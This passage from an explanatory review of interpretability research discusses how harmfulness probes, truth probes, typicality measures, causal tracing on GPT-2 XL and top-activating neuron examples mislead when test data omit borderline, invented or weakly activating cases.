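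| Harmless requests in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everyday requests from the training sources | at least 0.998 |
| Everyday requests from unfamiliar sources | 0.83–0.96 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 0.67–0.93 |

OR-Bench-Hard is a set of 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation process labeled safe, so some of the labels may be debatable.

The probe's errors depended heavily on where it read the activations. At the end of the request, it flagged 1% to 6% of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts and caught 27% to 51% of the unfamiliar harmful requests. At the last token before the model's answer, it caught 97% to 99% of these harmful requests but flagged 47% to 83% of OR-Bench-Hard. Cao and colleagues interpret the probe at this later position as measuring the model's inclination to refuse. This would explain the false alarms, because chat models tend to refuse OR-Bench-Hard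 prompts.

An earlier study found a much more dramatic failure. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell Alpaca instructions from malicious requests in one of two datasets, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions. On new examples from the same sources, accuracy was about 99% or higher for all seven models. On harmful requests from other datasets, it was mostly worse than a coin flip would give:

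| Test data | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79–95% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0–31% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4–43% |

Each of the last three rows covers only one class at a fixed threshold, so the figures can't show whether the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues argue that the probes had learned patterns of phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. To test this, they asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of a request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. In tests where GPT-4o also rephrased the innocent versions, the probes flagged at most about 17%. Schwarz instead kept the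 topic and changed the requested action, and many harmless requests were again misclassified as harmful.

The probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, while Schwarz's flagged at most 1.2%. The choice of threshold may explain much of this difference. Schwarz set the threshold just below the bulk of the AdvBench scores, while a standard classifier sets its boundary between the two training classes, where an unusual harmless prompt can cross it more easily. The probes also used different training data and different layers. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest therefore applies only to the probe and threshold tested, and Schwarz's own results show that it may not hold for another set of harmless requests.

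### Topic and wording as a rival explanation

These losses may have little to do with the missing cases near the boundary. The test requests also came from new sources, with different topics, wording and length. Classifiers tend to do worse on unfamiliar data, so the losses might have been just as large on new examples that were clear.

Wang and colleagues' results are good evidence for this explanation. The probes missed most AdvBench requests, even though these are blatantly harmful. The cause is more plausibly a difference in form than the absence of borderline requests from training, which is unlikely to make a probe miss such obvious cases. Alpaca consists of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions, so a probe trained on the two could partly be detecting questions. It would then tend to classify an AdvBench instruction as harmless.

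Training on alarming but harmless prompts also didn't prevent the loss. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for four models on the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. Both classes contain the same alarming words, so the probes couldn't rely on those words to separate them. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier. But at telling OR-Bench-Hard from prompts judged toxic in OR-Bench, they reached only 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. The drop of 0.09 to 0.24 is not much smaller than the one Schwarz found for probes trained on clear contrasts. However, XSTest has only 450 prompts, and probes trained on a larger set of contrasts might have transferred better.

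Schwarz's results also suggest that broader training data can help a lot, even without matched pairs. For three models, Schwarz trained probes on 3,008 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. The best of these probes adjusted for how activations vary within each class. It ranked all 70 pairs correctly and had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974. At a threshold chosen without the pairs, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 16% to 26% of their harmless partners.

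That is far better than the original probes did, but still much worse than the 0.2% of harmless requests the new probe flagged in the data used to set its threshold. It isn't clear what made the difference, because Schwarz changed the training data, the type of probe, the formatting and the way of combining tokens all at once. If the 19 harmless categories include legitimate work on dangerous topics, the probe was also trained on some of the cases missing from the original training set.

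Length may also have contributed to the false alarms. Schwarz's original probes used the highest value of each number across all tokens, which cannot fall as a request gets longer. Requests in the 70 pairs have 20 to 38 words, while XSTest prompts are single-sentence questions. If longer requests tend to score higher, length could explain why the Llama probe flagged almost all of the paired requests. It would explain the fall in AUROC less well, because the harmful and harmless requests had the same length limits.

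Tsatsos also tested the probes on 500 Alpaca instructions, which, like OR-Bench, were absent from the training data. The probes flagged 0% to 3% of the Alpaca instructions but 29% to 42% of OR-Bench-Hard, which suggests that a change of source can't explain all the false alarms. They were concentrated among requests that resemble harmful ones, as they would be if the probes were partly detecting alarming subject matter.

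Cao and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the two effects. AUROC fell from nearly 1 by 0.04 to 0.17 on everyday requests from unfamiliar sources and by 0.07 to 0.33 on OR-Bench-Hard. So the change of source might account for about half of the loss on OR-Bench-Hard, and the resemblance to harmful requests for the rest. This assumes that the same models had the smallest and largest losses in both cases. It also ignores OR-Bench-Hard's distinct writing style, which could make the effect of resemblance look larger than it is. A cleaner experiment would add same-topic harmless requests to the training data while keeping the source, wording and length the same, which none of these four studies did.

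The two explanations also overlap. In the example with two numbers, the topic misled the probe only because the training data had no harmless requests on dangerous topics. But adding borderline cases wouldn't remove a difference between questions and instructions unless those cases also varied in form.

Most of Schwarz's pairs are hard examples, not borderline ones. An automated judge given each of the 900 requests separately agreed with Schwarz's labels 94% of the time and answered "uncertain" for only 29 requests. Removing the pairs where it disagreed changed AUROC by at most 0.023, so doubtful labels don't explain the loss. But a confidence filter based on such a judge would have kept nearly all of these pairs, so the results are stronger evidence against collecting each class from a different source than against discarding disputed examples.

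Schwarz's procedure also left out disputed examples. Under its labeling rules, a request was "uncertain" if its action, target or authorization was unclear, and each pair had to contain one clearly harmful and one clearly harmless request. The test would therefore have excluded a question about how a malicious program spreads if the person didn't say why they were asking.

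## Experiments that put undefined and graded cases back

Schwarz's matched pairs can't show what a probe does with an input that fits neither label. Some researchers have studied this with truth probes by adding statements about places that don't exist. Others have kept the full range of a graded concept, such as birds from typical to unusual, and checked whether a model's activations vary along that range.

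### The statements behind truth probes

A truth probe classifies statements as true or false from the activations a model computes while processing them. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained such probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", along with negated sentences and pairs of sentences joined by "and". Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) combined this material with an earlier collection. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the topics in the combined dataset as animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, inventors, Spanish–English translations and assorted facts.

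Statements about where Paris is can be checked on a map, so they have an exact boundary between true and false. Probes separate such statements very well. Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on statements about animal classes, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and all four reached an AUROC of 1.0. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the same types of probe scored only 0.50 to 0.58, so the separation comes from the model rather than the probes. This doesn't show that the model represents truth as such, because other properties correlate with truth in simple sentences, such as how often two words occur together.

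A probe can fail badly on clear statements whose grammatical form was missing from its training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones. They may have been detecting whether the city and country match, which would give the false sentence "Paris is not in France" a high score. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms.

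### Invented cities as a third class

A truth probe with two classes has no correct answer for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because neither place exists. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes on such statements in 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Their three datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each has true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, which they label "neither".

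The researchers invented city names with a program that learns which letters tend to follow which in real names. They generated 500 and kept 219, after removing those that matched a place in a geographical database or nearly matched one in a web search. They wanted names the models could not have learned about, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the training data contained.

To give the two-class probes a fair chance, the researchers added a rule for abstaining. The rule uses a separate set of real statements to determine which scores are normal for each label. A label stays possible for a new statement unless the score would be among the worst 10% or so for a correct label. The probe gives a label if it is the only one still possible, and answers "neither" if both or neither remain.

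Suppose true statements nearly always score above 2 and false ones below −2. A statement that scores 0.3 is too low for "true" and too high for "false", so the probe abstains. If a statement about an invented city scores −3.1, the probe classifies it as false with high confidence. The rule can therefore detect statements about invented cities only if they score near the middle, and nothing in the probe's training makes them do so. Along the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues studied, words with no sentiment did score near the middle. For Llama 3 8B, however, most statements about invented cities got scores typical of true or false statements.

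Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for random guessing. If a is the accuracy, pₖ the share of statements that the probe puts in class k and tₖ the share that belong there, then

MCC = (a − Σpₖtₖ) / √((1 − Σpₖ²)(1 − Σtₖ²))

The formula makes it possible to calculate a useful reference point, the score of an imaginary probe that classifies every real statement correctly and splits the invented ones evenly between true and false. The table compares it with the average scores of the mean-difference probe with abstention and of a three-class probe, over all 16 models:

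| Dataset | Share of invented statements | Two-class probe | Three-class probe | Right on all real statements, wrong on all invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 24% | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Medicines | 14% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Words | 41% | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

On cities, the two-class probe scored about the same as the imaginary probe that misses every invented statement. The two-class probe probably caught some of them, because its abstention rule also rejects up to about a tenth of real statements, which lowers its score. A probe that rejected exactly a tenth of real statements and made no other mistakes on them would need to catch about 45% of the invented ones to score 0.68. On medicines and words, the two-class probe scored well below the imaginary probe, so it must have misclassified many real statements too.

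Abstaining sometimes works much better. The two-class probe that Bürger and colleagues designed to handle negation averaged 0.67 on cities, but its scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 across the models, with the highest from a version of Llama 3 tuned on medical text. So a two-class probe can separate invented cities from real ones in some models, but researchers can only find out which ones by testing on invented cities.

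### What the third class adds

The three-class probe consists of three classifiers, each of which separates one label from the other two, and a final step that turns their scores into probabilities. It also uses every token in the statement, not just the last. Using every token seems to matter less than adding the third class, because a simpler three-class probe that used only the last token did comparably well when it was also tested on the last token.

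The comparison still favors the three-class probe because its training data included invented names from the same program that produced the test names, while the two-class probe's training data had no invented names. The three-class probe might have learned to detect odd spellings instead of missing knowledge. When trained on words, it also succeeded on new topics, scoring 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines, but this doesn't rule out the spelling explanation because all three datasets use names generated in the same way.

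A better test would use real things that a model hasn't learned about, which have ordinary names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest statements about events after a model's training data ends. They acknowledge that invented names may be an imperfect stand-in for facts that are unknown, ambiguous or dependent on context.

Unfinished sentences also test undefined cases, without invented names. "The city of Tokyo is in" is neither true nor false until the next word appears. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied the mean-difference probe to every token in the city statements, it often made confident predictions before the claim was complete. Its MCC fell to between 0 and 0.31, depending on the model. The three-class probe's score hardly changed, but its training had included information about which part of each sentence completed the claim.

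They conclude from the two-class probe's errors that it relies on spurious proxies for truth. That may be too harsh, because a direction could track truth in statements about real things and still give arbitrary scores to statements about invented cities. They also pushed the model's activations along each probe's direction and checked whether the probability of the correct next words changed more than that of random words. It did in 41 of 48 combinations of model and dataset for the three-class probe's "true" direction, 40 for Bürger and colleagues' probe and 24 for the mean-difference probe. So at least one kind of two-class probe usually found a direction that affects the model's output, despite its trouble with undefined cases.

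Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites, because the "true" and "false" directions of their three-class probe don't point in exactly opposite ways. But adding a third class can produce this result on its own. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and truth and falsehood are exact opposites, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3). The average of the false and invented statements is (−0.5, 1.5), so the mean-difference direction for "true against the rest" is (1.5, −1.5). The direction for "false against the rest" is (−1.5, −1.5). These two directions are at right angles because both also point away from the invented statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a different type of classifier, but the same problem could affect it.

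These experiments do not test borderline truths. The researchers kept only simple statements with an unambiguous, verifiable truth value, to make sure they were measuring truth and not something else. That is a decent reason, but the restriction excludes statements such as "Istanbul is a European city", which is partly true because the city lies on two continents. A model might represent this statement as halfway between true and false, as firmly true, or in the same way as a statement about Staakess. The three-class results give no reason to expect one of these over the others.

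### Harder statements about familiar cities

Truth probes also do worse when a statement takes several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements that required the same kind of knowledge but more and more steps. A probe trained in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on easy statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC near 1.0. With five cities in the list, a newly trained probe reached only about 0.82. Nearly all of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three. The researchers suggest that a model can handle two cities by checking whether both are in the country, but has to count when there are three or more.

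Transfer was worse, with the probe trained on two-city lists scoring 0.57 on five-city lists, not much better than guessing. The researchers found a similar pattern in arithmetic. Probes did well on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", but a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. The difficulty with longer lists appeared in all four models they tested, which had about 2 to 9 billion parameters.

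These statements are hard but not borderline, since each has a definite answer. Someone who tested only statements like "The city of Paris is in France" could report near-perfect separation of truth from falsehood without knowing that it disappears when the model has to count to three. However, the low scores may describe the model accurately. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions, so a model may not have computed the answer by the last token. Longer lists also make longer sentences, which could affect the probe for unrelated reasons.

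A statement that is true or false to a person is still undecided for the model if the model hasn't computed the answer. The same problem may explain some of the errors on medicines in the three-class study. A statement about an obscure drug is labeled true if a medical database supports it, but a small model may contain no more information about that drug than about an invented one. Classifying the statement as "neither" then counts as an error, even though it may describe the model correctly.

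### Robins, penguins and typicality

Many concepts are graded even when nobody disputes what belongs to them. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category more representative than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. According to her prototype theory, this is because people combine the properties most members share into a prototype. Flying and singing are part of the prototype for birds, so a robin is closer to it than a penguin is.

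An item can be atypical of a category without being a borderline member. A penguin is an unusual bird but certainly a bird, while people may disagree about whether a rug is furniture. Experiments on typicality therefore test whether a model's activations preserve differences within a class, which is less demanding than testing whether they place disputed cases correctly.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, followed up a study by Shani and colleagues, who had found that language models recover human categories but largely miss typicality. Both studies used words that people had rated for typicality in classic psychology experiments. Bolik and colleagues put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded the activations at that word. To test categories, they clustered the words by similarity and compared the clusters with the human categories. To test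 typicality, they ranked each category's members by similarity to the category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared that ranking with the human one.

The clusters broadly matched the human categories, but for most categories the correlation between the typicality rankings and human ratings was close to zero. Bolik and colleagues had hoped a sparse autoencoder would help. This second network re-expresses an activation as a small set of active features, many of which people can interpret. Measuring similarity by how many features two words shared did no better on typicality and slightly worse on categories.

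A model could represent all birds far from all furniture but arrange the birds by size or habitat, so that the robin is no closer to "bird" than the penguin is. A probe that distinguishes birds from furniture would then be close to 100% accurate, but its score for a particular bird might be unrelated to how typical that bird is.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence that models lack typicality altogether. Bolik and colleagues' main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a tiny model by current standards, although they also tested others. Similarity to the category's name is also only one possible measure of typicality. The sentence "This is a penguin" doesn't mention birds, and a model might represent typicality along a direction that has little effect on overall similarity. Training a probe to predict the human ratings could test this.

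Evidence also suggests that larger models have this information. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, cite a study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. An earlier study of other models found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.41. Neither result comes from activations, so both show what a model can report, not how it represents typicality internally.

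### Typicality is easier when the gap is large

An experiment by Pedrotti and colleagues shows how much a typicality score depends on which comparisons a researcher includes. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of everyday things, such as dogs or drinking glasses, and calculated how readily each answer came to mind. For each of 187 categories, they paired the most readily produced answer with the least. Then they tested, in Italian, whether eight models assigned a higher probability to "A glass tumbler is a type of glass" than to "A shot glass is a type of glass".

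They grouped the pairs by the gap between the two human scores, which run from 0 to 1:

| Gap between the human scores | Average accuracy of eight models | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 47% | 59% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 52% | 61% |
| Above 0.4 | 61% | 70% |

Average accuracy over all the pairs was 53% or 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Keeping only the pairs with the largest gap would have raised it by seven or eight points. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that models have a modest sense of typicality, even though the average model did slightly worse than guessing on the closest pairs.

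The groups have only 55 to 75 pairs each, so the margin of error for a single model is more than ten points. Still, all eight models did better on the largest gaps than on the smallest, seven of them by more than ten points and the other by three. A bigger concern is that the probability a model gives a sentence also depends on how common its words are. People may also recall common phrases more easily, so some of the agreement may have little to do with typicality. And because the pairs come from the top and bottom of each list, the study doesn't cover the comparisons in between, which are likely to be even harder.

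### Sharp jumps between numbers

Some categories have real gaps between them in a model's activations. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found such gaps between numbers with different digit counts. Cacioli asked whether language models have something like categorical perception, the psychological effect in which people find two sounds or colors easier to tell apart if they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary.

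Cacioli put every whole number from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's activations over four sentences, and measured the distance between the averages for every pair of numbers. No number was left out for being close to the boundary at 10, so the design avoids the confidence filter.

Cacioli then compared two predictions of those distances. The smooth prediction is that the distance between two numbers is the difference between their logarithms. This gives 0.118 for 8 and 9, and 0.105 for 9 and 10, so 9 should be slightly closer to 10 than to 8. The other prediction adds 1 when one number has more digits than the other, which raises the distance between 9 and 10 to 1.105 and leaves the distance between 8 and 9 unchanged. Cacioli used rank correlation to measure how well each prediction matched the order of the actual distances in the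 middle layers of six models.

| Boundary tested | Type | Change in correlation from adding a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exact: one digit to two | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| 15 | None, for comparison | Negative in all six models |
| 100 | Exact: two digits to three | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| 150 | None, for comparison | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| About 22 °C | Fuzzy: cold to hot | −0.069 to −0.009 |

Adding the jump at 10 and at 100 improved the fit in every middle layer of every model. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighboring numbers elsewhere, while the steps around 15 were not unusual. This is good evidence that separation can be real, because a smooth representation tested on the full range of numbers would not produce a jump at 10 and none at 15.

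The larger improvement at 100 doesn't necessarily mean the jump there is larger. The logarithms of the numbers around that boundary, 70 to 130, differ by at most 0.62, compared with 1.61 for the numbers from 4 to 20. Adding 1 therefore changes the predicted ranking much more at 100, so the two improvements are on different scales.

The boundary at 10 is exact regardless of how a model processes it, since every whole number has a definite number of digits. It reflects how people write numbers, not their size. In most of the models, a number with more digits takes up more tokens, but this can't fully explain the jump at 10, because the two Llama models also show it and represent "9" and "10" as one token each. When Cacioli asked the five chat models to sort the numbers by digit count, only Gemma and Qwen switched answers at or near 10, so a gap in the activations doesn't guarantee that a model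 can use the category when asked.

The temperature result is closer to the borderline cases that filters remove, since people have no agreed point at which cold becomes hot. The smooth prediction fitted better in all six models, as it would for a graded representation, but the test is less convincing than the one for digits. The temperatures ran from −20 to 100 °C, so the written numbers also changed sign and length, which could hide a small jump. Cacioli also had to choose where to put the boundary, and a test for a jump at 22 °C could miss a model that switches from cold to hot at 30 °C, or at different points for weather and bathwater.

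## Selecting on the model's own correct answers and strongest activations

Confidence filters also affect interpretability research that doesn't use probes. Researchers who study how a model recalls facts often keep only the prompts it answers correctly. Those who label parts of a model often look only at the inputs that activate each part most strongly.

### Causal tracing and the facts GPT-2 XL got right

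The language model GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which of the model's activations matter for such an answer.

The method runs the same prompt three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers save every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation probably carries information the model uses to produce the answer.

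Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At the subject's last token, restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighboring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers store facts about the subject and retrieve them at this token. This idea has strongly influenced later work on how language models recall facts.

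The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. To find facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the researchers had it continue the opening of each statement. They kept the text if the model named the correct answer before any other capitalized word, and used everything before the answer as the prompt. This procedure keeps correct answers regardless of how the model arrived at them, and it lets the model write part of its own prompt.

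### Shortcuts and obscure subjects among the correct answers

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and flagged 510 that the model may have answered using a shortcut. In 335 of these, the wording suggested the answer even without the subject. For example, one prompt ended with "plays the sport of ice", which suggests "hockey" whoever the athlete is. In another 155, the subject's name suggested the answer, as an Italian-sounding name suggests Italy. The remaining 20 had both problems.

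The researchers also found about 365 prompts on subjects that were probably too obscure for the model to have memorized, judging by Wikipedia page views. Of these, 172 were also among the 510. Only about 478 prompts, or 40% of the total, passed both checks.

These counts are rough. The filters detect whether a shortcut was available, not whether the model used it. The name filter prompts GPT-2 XL for the country or city where a name is common, and flags the original prompt if its answer is among the ten likeliest next tokens. It would flag a prompt about an Italian composer whose name the model associates with Italy, even if the model had also memorized the composer's nationality. This filter flagged well over four-fifths of the prompts it could check, so 510 may be too high. But CounterFact has only one wording per fact, and the researchers needed several to detect a lucky guess, so some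 of the 478 may be guesses.

Adding noise to the subject made the correct answer more likely for 22 prompts, which is more direct evidence that some answers did not depend on the subject. The filters had flagged the wording of 18 of these prompts. For example, GPT-2 XL always completed "is affiliated with the religion of" with "Islam".

### Four scenarios and what tracing found in each

Saynova and colleagues then built datasets, called PRISM, to separate the ways a model might complete a sentence. They used three criteria: whether completing the sentence requires a fact, whether the prediction is confident (among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt), and whether the prediction relies on memory or on a shortcut.

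| Scenario | Selection | Example, with GPT-2 XL's prediction | Where restoring activations helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | The next word is not a name or number | "Benjamin later joined a number of" (other) | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
| Guesswork | Obscure subject; prediction appears for only one paraphrase | "Joseph Clay was originally from" (Ohio) | Late layers, last token of the prompt |
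| Shortcut | Invented subject; confident prediction; one type of shortcut detected | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" (Japan) | No single position |
| Exact recall | Well-known subject; confident and correct prediction; no shortcut detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" (Singapore) | Middle layers, last token of the subject |

Only exact recall clearly reproduced the pattern that Meng and colleagues had found. Results for two Llama 2 models led to the same conclusions.

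A second type of experiment suggests that late layers also matter for shortcuts. The researchers converted each layer's output into a word prediction to see where the final answer first appeared. For shortcuts, it often came from the feed-forward layers at the last token of the prompt. They also blocked the flow of information from the subject's tokens to that last token. This lowered the probability of the prediction by up to 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but had little effect for shortcuts. The small effect is odd for shortcuts based on names, since the model needs information from the name to associate it with Japan. The researchers say these small effects need more analysis.

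When researchers mixed exact recall, shortcuts and guesswork in roughly equal shares, tracing still highlighted the middle layers at the subject's last token, even though two-thirds of the prompts involved no exact recall. Averaging can hide this mixture partly because confident predictions have more probability to lose and recover. Suppose noise cuts the probability of a recalled fact from 60% to 10%, and restoring a middle-layer activation raises it to 40%. For each of two guesses, noise cuts the probability from 6% to 2%, and the same restoration raises it to 3%. The average recovery is 10.7 percentage points, and the recalled fact contributes 94% of it.

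Saynova and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each recovery by the probability lost. In the example, the three prompts then count as 60%, 25% and 25%. The peak in the mixed data became weaker but didn't disappear.

### A filter that was too loose

Meng and colleagues had good reason to exclude the prompts that GPT-2 XL got wrong, since a study of how a model recalls facts has to select cases of recall. But correctness was too loose a filter. It kept shortcuts and probably lucky guesses, much as the correctness filter in the toy model kept borderline reviews that noise had pushed to the right side. A stricter filter gave a clearer result, which supported the original hypothesis about the middle layers. The error was to treat a pattern averaged over correct answers as the way the model produces correct answers in general. Meng and colleagues had published exceptions, including a low-confidence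 trace in which the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing".

PRISM leaves out predictions that appear for two, three or four paraphrases, because its rules for building the datasets class them as neither guesswork nor confident. These predictions may reflect facts that the model has partly learned. The main tracing results also come from the predictions with the highest probabilities in each scenario. In low-probability samples, the last token of the prompt mattered more. The four scenarios therefore probably look more distinct in PRISM than they would across everything the model predicts.

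The groups also differ in their subjects, which are invented in all the shortcut prompts and well known in the exact-recall prompts, so some of the differences in the traces could come from the names themselves. Predictions in the guesswork group don't have to be correct. The 1,322 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,322 separate facts would.

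Even with this selection, the tracing results for the scenarios overlap. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the scenario from the tracing results for a single prompt. Its accuracy was 73% for GPT-2 XL, compared with 25% for guessing. It misclassified about a fifth of the exact-recall prompts as shortcuts. A trace is therefore some evidence of how the model reached an answer, but not enough to identify the scenario for a single prompt reliably.

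### Why the strongest examples look coherent

Researchers make a similar selection when they try to interpret a neuron, meaning one of the numbers in an activation. They usually run a large collection of text through the model, list the inputs for which that number is highest, and look for something those inputs have in common.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) shows how selecting on the strongest activations can mislead researchers studying BERT, an early language model. In a dataset of Quora questions, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were descriptions of historical events that began with a date. In novels, they were descriptions of characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each list on its own suggested a clear meaning for the neuron,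 but the three meanings were unrelated.

The researchers asked two annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in activation space. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the neuron to represent that pattern. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

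Even a random direction can give coherent results. Suppose each activation has two numbers. Questions about songs cluster around (4, 1), questions about recipes around (1, 4), and questions about visas around (−3, −2). A researcher picks a random direction that happens to score each question as the first number plus half the second. Songs score about 4.5, recipes 3 and visas −4. The top ten questions will all be about songs, because similar sentences have similar activations and one cluster has to score highest. In a dataset without songs, the top ten would be about recipes, even though the direction has no special connection with either topic.

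Bolukbasi and colleagues give a similar explanation. Their four datasets occupied different regions of BERT's activation space, and the patterns came mainly from clusters of similar sentences within each region. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since one reported an average of 0.56 per set and another 1.6.

They did find signs of more consistent meanings when they looked at each neuron's whole range of values. They divided the values into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and counted how often common words appeared in each. In a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, it did so in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. The words were mostly very common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", so they don't suggest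 a clear label for these neurons either.

### What the strongest examples leave out

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are a tiny part of what it responds to. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activation accounted for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. Inputs that activated the neuron less strongly were often very different from those that activated it most. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that neurons in image models got different kinds of descriptions at low and high activation, and that the models used several activation ranges in their decisions.

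Many researchers now study features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, hoping that each feature will have a single meaning. But the examples that activate a feature most strongly can still be unrepresentative of the rest. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the strongest examples for one feature were about nuclear weapons, while weaker ones were about international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan. For another feature, the strongest examples were about the Space Shuttle, but only some of the weaker ones were related to spacecraft.

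Weak activations could therefore be borderline cases or noise. A feature for nuclear weapons might respond slightly to other military topics because they are related, in which case "nuclear weapons" is too narrow a name. The Space Shuttle feature's unrelated examples look more like noise, or a second meaning. Researchers who look only at the strongest examples can't tell which explanation is right.

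Checking a description only against the strongest inputs also fails to detect descriptions that are too broad. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), this check measures only recall, which here means the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description. Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs includes 2,000 of animals, 100 of which show dogs, and a neuron responds to all the dog photographs and nothing else. The description "animals" fits every photograph that activates the neuron, so its recall is 100%. But it also fits 1,900 photographs that don't activate the neuron. Over the full set, the correlation between "is an animal" and "activates the neuron" is only 0.20, compared with 1.0 for "is a dog".

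Measuring that correlation with human raters is expensive because most photographs don't contain the concept. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Instead, they sampled images more often if the neuron was strongly active and a cheap model detected the concept. To avoid biasing the result, they gave those images less weight, so an image ten times as likely to be in the sample counted a tenth as much.

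This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling for the same accuracy. A better way of combining the raters' answers cut the cost by another factor of five, and the two changes together brought the full study from $108,000 down to $720. However, the test with real raters used only five neurons, chosen for clear concepts such as "lizard", so the savings might be smaller for concepts on which people disagree.

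### Descriptions from the whole range

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) tested how the choice of examples changes a feature's description. The researchers showed a language model 40 texts that activated a feature and asked it to describe what the texts had in common. For a feature active on 10,000 tokens, the 40 strongest examples are 0.4% of the total. The researchers compared descriptions based on the strongest examples, random examples, and examples from every tenth of the activation range.

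They scored the descriptions for more than 500 features, using 100 texts that activated each feature (ten from each tenth of its activation range) and 100 that didn't. In the detection test, a language model read the description and judged which texts would activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether the highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

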